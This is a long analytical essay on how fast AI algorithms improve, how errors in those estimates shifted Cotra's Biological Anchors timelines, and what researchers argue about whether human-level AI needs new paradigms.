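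More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that

score = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*,

where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they needed groups of models that differed only in compute, and they had just three, all from Meta's Llama series, with twelve models in total. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The first two Llama groups alone gave factors of 5 and 4, and the third gave 20. Because *k* sits in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer enormously.

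Companies also differ in skill, but the 2024 study treated all models from the same date as if they used equally good methods. Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this can bias the result, because the quality of a developer's methods may affect how much compute it uses. If developers with better methods tend to train smaller models, small models will perform surprisingly well, and the analysis will underestimate the contribution of compute and overestimate that of algorithms. The error is reversed if the best developers train the largest models. Ho called the criticism potentially devastating and said progress could be up to nine times slower than his study had estimated.

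Most estimates also leave out much of what happens after the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies publish too little about the compute they use in later stages, where models learn to follow instructions and to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI has also estimated that early reasoning models had about a tenfold advantage on some science and mathematics tests. Ho's guess of 10 times a year is higher than most older figures partly because it includes the later stages.

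### Better data counted as better algorithms

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, appeared almost six years apart. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet both are Transformers and their designs differ fairly modestly. Beren Millidge thinks the efficiency gain came mainly from the training text. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever improvement remains after subtracting the effect of compute.

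Companies have replaced raw web pages with text that they filter carefully, commission from experts or generate with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. This apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, without which DistilBERT could not have been made.

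In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured the effects of data and model design separately. They took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the different combinations from scratch, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, and six years of better designs gave a gain of 3.7.

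Together, the newest data and design improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying their separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would have given a total about three times as high, an overestimate like the one in the ablation experiments.

The rate is about half the 2024 study's figure of 3 times a year, and there are good reasons for it to be lower. Patel and Han trained only small models, so they could not see gains that appear at scale. They did not test text generated by other models. They also point out that many inventions of the period made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable or within memory limits, which does not show up as savings in a small run. The figure for data, however, could be too high for the largest models. These have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need a great deal of it, so they gain less than small models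 do when somebody picks out the best pages.

### Catching up

Some of the highest estimates measure how quickly developers can repeat what others have already done. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, set thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, such as a score of 20 or 25. For each threshold, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to them. Averaged over the thresholds, with more weight on those he trusted most, the compute needed fell about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the median was a 16-fold fall.

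The separate lines gave estimates ranging from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The steepest line began with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with far less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. One commenter thought a few such models explained the whole result. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and still got an average of 44 times a year, with the median unchanged. The commenter then withdrew that objection but kept his other doubts about the method. Newer models may also score well because developers trained them with these benchmarks in mind.

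Considering all the evidence, Scher expected a catch-up rate of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Much lower estimates of progress at the frontier can also be right, because catching up is easier. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up rates therefore help to predict how soon a capability will spread to developers with less money, but they are a poor guide to when anyone will first achieve a new one.

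### A steady stream or a few large steps?

For the first stage of language model training, the evidence favours a few large changes whose benefits grew with compute, plus steady improvement in data. The smooth curve in the 2024 study does not show that ideas arrived smoothly, because a single invention would have produced much the same curve as compute grew steadily over the years. The weakness of this account is that it extrapolates from small LSTMs, and nobody is likely to pay to train an enormous one as a check.

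Progress in image recognition seems to have come more from many medium-sized ideas. Hernandez and Brown compared how much compute different networks needed to reach the same accuracy. Each record-setting network needed between 1.2 and 4.3 times less compute than the one before, so growing compute cannot have inflated the gains. Scale does not fully explain progress in language models either. Ho notes that they improved considerably in the year before his review although training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

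If compute keeps growing at its past rate, forecasters can extend the old trend under either account, because the trend already includes the effect of growing compute. If compute stopped growing, the two accounts would lead to very different forecasts. If new ideas alone bring a steady threefold gain each year, three years without more compute would still bring a 27-fold gain. At the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured with compute held fixed, the total would be about fourfold. A forecaster who believes that most past progress came from scale should therefore plot algorithmic progress against compute instead of time.

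Some improvements that look worthless in small experiments may also prove useful with more compute. Forethought argues that this makes past progress a weaker guide to the future, since the methods that become useful at the next scale could be better or worse than those found so far. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would slow both the discovery of new methods and the gains from old ones.

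Neither way of extending the trend accounts for another change as large as the Transformer. The language model data from 2012 to 2023 include only one such change, which is too few to estimate how often they happen.

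## How far does an error about algorithms move the forecast date?

A forecaster who assumes the wrong rate of algorithmic progress can miss by a decade or more. The best-documented case is the 2020 Biological Anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

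### From a brain to a date

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough, and tried to work out how much. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out her main calculation:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, which counts as roughly one operation, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
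2. Human designs are often less efficient than evolution's, so a machine might need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶.
3. At about ten operations per weight, such a machine would have 10¹⁵ weights, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.
4. Judging by earlier training runs, training it would take about 10³⁰ operations if it could learn from tasks lasting minutes, 10³³ if the tasks lasted hours and 10³⁶ if they lasted years.

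Cotra added three other analogies and gave each estimate a weight:

| Analogy | Operations needed, with the algorithms of 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, tasks of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What a brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| What all animals' nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
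| Learning as many weights as the human genome could hold | 10³³ | 10% |

A human takes about 10⁹ seconds to grow up, which at 10¹⁵ operations a second gives 10²⁴ operations. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ operations a second for each animal. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber other animals. The weights on Cotra's estimates add up to only 90%. Davidson (2023) points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the framework allows for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough.

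Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the training. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the necessary compute every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that. The forecast date is when that spending would be enough to pay for the training.

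Epoch AI considered the compute requirement significantly harder to estimate than these trends, but the largest known error was in one of the trends.

### The input with the least research behind it

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her numbers were still in flux and asked readers not to spread the key graphs without their context.

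Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also cited a study of software for a standard set of planning problems, which found that the solving time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. She knew of one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, but did not examine it in detail. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped with the report, told her that its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

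Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving an image recognition score, but couldn't do the same for transformative AI because nobody had trained such a system. She also thought it might require separate progress in vision, language and movement. Her reasons were sensible, and she acknowledged that other people might adjust the figure in the opposite direction. Her adjustment lowered the yearly improvement from a factor of about 1.7 to about 1.3. By later estimates, language models were improving roughly threefold a year at the time.

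Changing several of the model's inputs together does not show how much each one matters, because their effects can offset each other. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights on the analogies, cut to a tenth the share of GDP that a developer would spend, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up progress in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look robust, but some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later.

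### Checking the inputs five years later

Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures John Crox had collected in 2025 to check a later model. Each year, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.6 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7.

Until mid-2025, Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very good, and her serious mistake was about algorithms. She expected the largest training run in 2025 to cost a billion dollars, at four times as many operations per dollar as in 2020, which comes to 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Estimates of the largest run by the middle of that year were about twice as high.

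Alexander writes that Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. This seems to be a slip, because 3.6 is his own figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give a lower figure:

1.32 (cheaper compute) × 1.41 (more spending) × 1.32 (better algorithms) ≈ 2.5.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Crox had set out to check, originally assumed about the same growth. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson kept the idea of effective compute and assumed that AGI would come from improving and scaling up existing methods. He added a feedback effect, in which AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

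Crox's corrected inputs moved the date of full automation of the economy in Davidson's model from about 2040, under its standard settings, to about 2030, but the corrected growth rates explain only part of this shift. On their own, they brought the date forward to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he admitted that this percentage was hard to base on evidence. With both changes, his central scenario reached full automation in 2028, and the average of his three scenarios was 2030.

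These checks show that Cotra's inputs were wrong, but transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows how far off her date was. Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Yet in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median date of 2050 for a different milestone, even assuming it arrives this century.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rates matter. If effective compute must grow by *G* orders of magnitude (factors of ten), compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, then

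years = *G* ÷ log₁₀(*c* × *a*).

Alexander puts the distance that Cotra's model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, this gives:

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | none | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.6 | 2 | 7.2 | 14 | 2034 |
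| 3.6 | 3 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| 3.6 | 10 | 36 | 8 | 2028 |
| 3.6 | 50 | 180 | 5 | 2025 |

Cotra's growth rates for the period after 2025 give a date close to her median of 2052. The match is partly luck, since she expected faster growth before 2025 and a limit on spending later. Correcting only the algorithms would shorten the time from 30 years to 16, and correcting only the compute would shorten it to 18. So although the algorithms were the main error up to 2025, Cotra's assumption that spending would then slow down affects the date almost as much.

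The algorithmic gains of 2, 10 and 50 are the low end, best guess and high end of Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI. With everything else fixed, the earliest and latest dates they produce are nine years apart. The earliest date has already passed, so if algorithms have improved fiftyfold every year since 2020, human-level AI must need more than twelve orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, or something besides effective compute.

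The table assumes constant growth, which is unlikely to last. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that only while they use a rising share of the chips or run for longer.

In 2025, one of the AI Futures forecasters expected training compute to grow 1.55 times a year in the early 2030s. If growth dropped to that rate in 2028, effective compute would by then have covered 8.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rest would take until about 2034, two years later than in the table. But progress in algorithms may itself depend on growing compute. If it slowed to 1.57 times a year, the rate Patel and Han measured with compute held fixed, the date would be about 2038.

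The calculation also assumes that the computing requirement is known. Tasks that take years raise that requirement by three orders of magnitude over tasks that take hours. An error of that size moves the date by about seven and a half years at Cotra's growth rate, or about three years at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest analogies roughly cancel out, so a model using only a brain-sized network and tasks that take hours to days gives almost the same answer as Cotra's full mixture.

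David Schneider-Joseph found a less obvious problem with the starting point, as Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's requirement is supposed to assume the algorithms of 2020. To estimate how much worse than the brain those algorithms were, she used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by nine and a half orders of magnitude in twenty years, which is equivalent to about nine years at the measured growth rate.

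### One weak input or a flawed method?

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. He mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost as an aside. He praised Cotra for saying how little time she had spent on it, but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about hardware prices but right that one or two inputs determined the result.

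Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she used single values for growth rates that were uncertain and could change, which made the model overconfident. If she had considered algorithmic gains of 1.3, 3 and 10 times a year equally likely, with compute growing 3.6 times a year, the forecast dates would have been 2038, 2032 and 2028. A forecast based only on the first rate leaves out the two earlier dates and doesn't show how much a few more weeks of research on algorithms could have improved it. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median he considers current.

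Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a fictional dialogue published in December 2021 that the method would fail even with a better figure for algorithms. He argued that the first human-level AI would use compute in ways nobody could yet describe, so we can't infer how much a machine will need from how much a brain uses. He compared this to predicting that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts, because a brain runs on about 20 watts.

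Alexander's 2022 essay illustrates a related mistake with an imaginary scientist in Victorian Britain who has never heard of rockets and tries to predict the date of the first spaceship. He reasons that the Moon travels through space, so a ship as big as the Moon could too. He measures ships carefully, finds that the largest are doubling in length about every 18 years, and calculates when they will be as big as the Moon. Alexander chose the numbers so that the answer would be 2052.

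Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's algorithmic rate against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times as efficient since 2006, so researchers with 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 using 2006 methods. They should also have been able to match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute, without the Transformer or any other technique invented after 2017. He found this unbelievable. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a 77-fold gap between LSTMs and Transformers for the largest models of 2017, which supports his view.

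Christiano's comparison of chess programs shows why both sides could cite history. A team with a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Running the old program on modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware contributed more. But almost no amount of computing power would have brought the 1995 program up to the level of 2015. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore describes fairly well how the computing power needed for old achievements falls, but it describes much less well how new achievements become possible.

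Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to experiment with them. If so, a forecast of compute already partly accounts for new methods. The history of neural networks fits this fairly well, though LSTM is an exception. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, so Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new approach would take over from it by 2040.

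In early 2026, Alexander judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened. The main surprise came in 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, but he thought this change was too small to explain Cotra's error. Someone replied on the forum LessWrong three days later that long reasoning was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. A commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers cannot scale it up as far as they can scale training.

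Alexander has the better case on the size of the effect. Even if reasoning helps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, as Epoch AI estimated for some tests, that equals about a year of growth at the measured rate. This conclusion would not hold if the advantage were much larger on the tasks that matter most for human-level AI.

The LessWrong reply is more convincing about the analogies. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing and make unrelated errors, but only if there is reason to trust the methods. Two implausible estimates are not evidence for a plausible one just because they lie equally far on either side of it.

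Yudkowsky expected human-level AI before 2050 because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the decades they had to look. Most forecasts have since moved closer to his. But he deliberately gave no probabilities for particular years, so nobody can score his forecast as strictly as Cotra's.

### When AI improves the algorithms

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a pace set in advance. Newer models make the pace depend on how much research is done, and assume that AI will do more of the research as it gets better. If AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms might improve ninefold (3 × 3) in a year instead of threefold. Four remaining orders of magnitude would then take about 2.6 years instead of 3.9, unless a shortage of compute for experiments slowed the research.

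How much AI will speed up research is another poorly known input, and revising it can move a date by years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model the group had built for the *AI 2027* scenario. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Their 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200. In July 2026, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo's update on the pace of events moved the scenario's final events about six months earlier.

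METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the group's model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model's median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. That is an improvement of about 2.2 to 6 times a year from early 2026, so even this simpler model allows a wide range of rates of algorithmic progress.

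### Uncertainty on both sides

A flawed forecast can give a date that is too late, and the corrected inputs to Cotra's report all implied an earlier one. Some critics nonetheless took the report's flaws as a reason to stop worrying about early dates. Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which, because nobody can be sure of the forecast, people go on believing that nothing unusual will happen.

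Doubting a model can make both very early and very late dates more likely. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI before 2028, 80% between 2028 and 2040, and 10% later or never. Without the model, a forecaster would say 25%, 35% and 40%. If the forecaster only half trusts the model, they should average the two estimates, which gives 17.5%, 57.5% and 25%.

Uncertainty about a growth rate stretches the late side of a forecast more than the early side. If compute grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms add a tenfold yearly gain, which is Ho's best guess, a combined gain of twelve orders of magnitude takes about eight years. If the true gain from algorithms is five times larger, the wait is only about two years shorter, but if it is five times smaller, the wait is about six years longer. AI that speeds up its own development could have the opposite effect.

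Cotra's error does not confirm a forecast of human-level AI in 2028. She underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, but Moravec's 1979 forecast was too early because he expected thinking machines as soon as the hardware was available. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his imagined opponent from Open Philanthropy similarly argues that a new paradigm might arrive soon and make AI much cheaper, or that deep learning might be unable to reach human level and the world might then wait decades for somebody to have the right idea.

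## Does human-level AI need an insight nobody has had yet?

Most AI researchers seem to think so. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey's phrase "scaling up" can be read narrowly or broadly. In the narrow sense, it means giving existing models more chips and text. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that scaling up "also involves innovation". In that broader sense, it includes the many changes companies make between one model and the next. The 76% figure also doesn't show when respondents expect human-level AI, because a respondent could answer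 "very unlikely" and still expect the missing idea within a year or two.

### Nearly there or nowhere near

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debates this question with Abram Demski. Both write about the risks of advanced AI. Demski puts the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50%. Benson-Tilsen does not think AGI is extremely likely even within ten years.

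Demski began with a trend. He judged that OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote like a primary school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high school student in 2020 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and he thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn from text that people wrote, so human level is just where one would expect them to stop. Demski accepted this and turned to the ways in which companies have already raised that ceiling:

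1. A model that only learns to predict text can at best match what people have written down in large amounts.
2. In late 2022 OpenAI released a model trained on human ratings of its answers as well. This raised the ceiling to what people can recognise as a good answer, which is often better than what they can write.
3. In September 2024 OpenAI released one trained on problems whose answers a program can check. On those problems, human judgement no longer sets the limit.

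Demski expects more changes of this kind in the next four years. His case therefore depends less on scale than on the companies' record of finding a new method when the old one stops producing gains.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that people have found only a few of them. Evolution had far longer to search, and had rich feedback on what worked. A small child learns what a chair is largely alone and attaches the word later, whereas a language model starts from other people's words. Models also need far more data than people do, and do worse on unfamiliar tasks than a person with the same knowledge would. Benson-Tilsen suspects that people who expect AGI soon are assuming that success on familiar tasks will keep extending to new ones, and he asks what justifies this.

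On data, Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. By adjusting the models' design and training on the same data repeatedly, entrants reached about the level of GPT-2. This shows that Transformers can learn from much less text than companies usually give them. But GPT-2 is far less capable than an adult, and nobody has shown that the same adjustments would work for models as capable as today's best.

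An audience member at one of their debates objected that Demski could always suggest a fix for a named flaw, but there would always be more flaws. Demski replied that developers who miss a flaw can try again. He added that models can speed up progress without having every human ability, as long as they become good enough at AI research to help find the remaining ideas.

Part of Benson-Tilsen's case is now weaker. Demski had agreed with him that a model asked to prove a new theorem would typically write something plausible that assumed its conclusion. In 2026 models proved many conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove, so whatever models lack does not stop them from solving hard new problems. It may still stop them from inventing new concepts. A proof can combine known ideas, such as the trick that Roman Sauer recognised as his own, in a new way, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that models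 can produce ideas that their training text does not contain.

### One or two more breakthroughs

Hassabis takes a position in between. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His main candidate was continual learning. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so new results are lost once the text containing them is no longer in the model's input. He also listed better memory, more efficient use of long texts, and long-term planning. His standard for AGI is high, since it requires every cognitive ability of the human mind, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity.

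Hassabis's predicted dates then changed quickly. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) covers them up to October, and 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026) is a Chinese transcript of a talk he gave at MIT in December.

| Statement in 2026 | Time until AGI | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5 to 10 years | Continual learning, memory, planning |
| June | 3 to 5 years | Not specified; in April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck |
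| October | 2 to 3 years | Hard problems, none of them insurmountable |
| 3 December | Perhaps only a few years | Consistency and originality |

In nine months Hassabis moved his estimate from the early or middle 2030s to 2028 or 2029. Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign, and he may revise it again. His list of obstacles also changed. By December he was concerned that models fail at basic questions while doing well on very hard ones, and that they cannot yet pose a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. He considers posing such a question much harder than proving the hypothesis. It is unclear whether he thinks somebody has solved continual learning or that AGI can do without it.

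Hassabis has also been wrong about which insights were necessary. When he founded DeepMind, he expected language to be much harder than it turned out to be, because he thought a system would first need a deep grasp of abstract concepts. AI became a commercial technology "a bit quicker than we anticipated", he said at MIT (Zewe, 2026, *What does it mean to be a scientist*). Someone who lists what today's models lack may be making the same mistake.

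Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, considers the missing idea more important. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

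He thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Companies train models intensively on tasks that resemble the tests, so test scores overstate how useful the models are. His example is a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

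Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years for AI that learns as people do and goes on to surpass them, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI’s future* (2025). He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that is looking for the missing idea. In July 2026 he said the company had research "worthy of scaling up", and Nvidia agreed to provide about ten times as much computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that the company had not released any notable models or papers by then, so outsiders could not judge whether Sutskever had found the idea. He needed a large computer to find out himself. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

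### Language models as the wrong base

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus both think that AI research made a mistake by turning to language models, but they disagree about how much of the current approach to abandon. In Scott Alexander's summary, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

One of LeCun's arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going wrong, and the model cannot recover, the chance that *n* steps all go right is

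(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the formula wrongly assumes that mistakes can't be repaired. Models now write out thousands of steps of reasoning and still reach correct answers, because they often notice a mistake and go back. LeCun's other main argument is that text alone teaches a system too little about the physical world. This has held up better, since robots still lag well behind programs that work with text.

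Richard Sutton is also a sceptic, although many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of scaling. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that keep learning from their own experience, because he thinks the world is too complicated for any fixed model of it. The best-known obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network learns something new by overwriting the weights that held something old. Sutton calls it "totally curable". He has founded a company to build such agents, so he has a commercial reason for confidence, as Hassabis and Sutskever do.

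Hassabis rejects the idea that language models are a dead end. He is sure that large models of this kind will be a key component of AGI, and his only doubt is whether they will be all of it. He is also open to hybrids like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a human-designed search procedure. This brings him fairly close to Marcus. The date depends most on whether a new system could reuse what companies already have. If it can run on the same chips and learn from an existing language model, having started from the "wrong base" might delay AGI by a year or two.

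### A brain-like algorithm that arrives suddenly

Steven Byrnes, who argued that the measured pace of algorithmic progress is largely an artefact, thinks that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning algorithm in the brain's cortex that nobody has yet worked out. He expects a machine version to be unimpressive until it is almost complete. He guesses that once it does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, superintelligence would take no more than 30 more person-years of work.

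Critics reply that evolution only keeps changes that are useful at the time, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful too, and companies would soon combine them with language models. The first version might also need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does, and closing that gap would take time. An inventor doesn't have to follow evolution's order, though. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a finished engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

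Large jumps in performance have been rare in the history of technology, which counts against Byrnes's view. He accepts this and offers a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. If he is right, forecasters couldn't use a steady trend in language models to predict when the jump might come.

### Nine more years?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander argued against the inference, which many people make, that human-level AI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. He estimated the wait for another advance as big as the Transformer using Lindy's Law, the rule that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted.

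The rule follows from a simple assumption. Let *T* be the number of years from the Transformer to its successor, and *t* the number that have passed. If today is a random moment in that period, the fraction already over, *t* ÷ *T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds *s* more years if *T* is greater than *t* + *s*, which means that the fraction is less than *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). The probability of this is

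*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

Alexander dates the Transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so *t* is 9 or 16:

| Chance that the successor has arrived | After the Transformer | After deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Even someone who is certain that a new paradigm is necessary should therefore give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. Alexander points out that people who expect no new paradigm think AGI will take about that long.

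The rule is almost the same as Laplace's rule of succession, and it has the same weakness. It uses only the time that has passed, so it goes wrong when little time has passed. One year after the Transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of a successor by 2026. Whether there has been a successor depends on whether reasoning models count as one.

Alexander also chose his landmarks in hindsight. His list goes from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010 and leaves out backpropagation, which a forecaster in 1995 would surely have included. Backpropagation had become popular nine years earlier, so the rule would have given the same odds as in 2026: a 25% chance of the next paradigm within three years, by 1998, and a 50% chance within nine, by 2004. Alexander dates that paradigm to 2010, which is well within the rule's range, but somebody who had planned for 2004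 would have waited another six years, or eight for AlexNet.

The estimate also depends on whether we measure the wait in years or in amount of research. Suppose the amount of AI research per year has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so. The field will then do as much research in the next 2.7 years as it did in the last nine, so the median wait falls from nine years to 2.7, and the 25% point from three years to about one. Alexander similarly calls his figures an upper bound, since AI now has many more researchers and will soon have AI researchers as well. He thinks this should at least make up for the easiest ideas being found first. Benson-Tilsen would answer that adding researchers helps little if each idea depends on the one before, and if most researchers work on variations of the same method.

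The rule also assumes that one new paradigm is enough. If human-level AI needs two, one after the other, and they arrive at the same unknown rate, the chance of having both within *s* years is the square of the chance of having one. The chance then reaches 25% after nine years instead of three, and 50% after about 22 years instead of nine.

Finally, developers need time to make a new idea work. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time building bigger computers, which now exist, so a company that believed in a new paradigm could train it at full size almost at once. He adds that companies have no reason to look for another approach while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, he says, they would try the alternatives "already lying around" and carry on after a few months of confusion.

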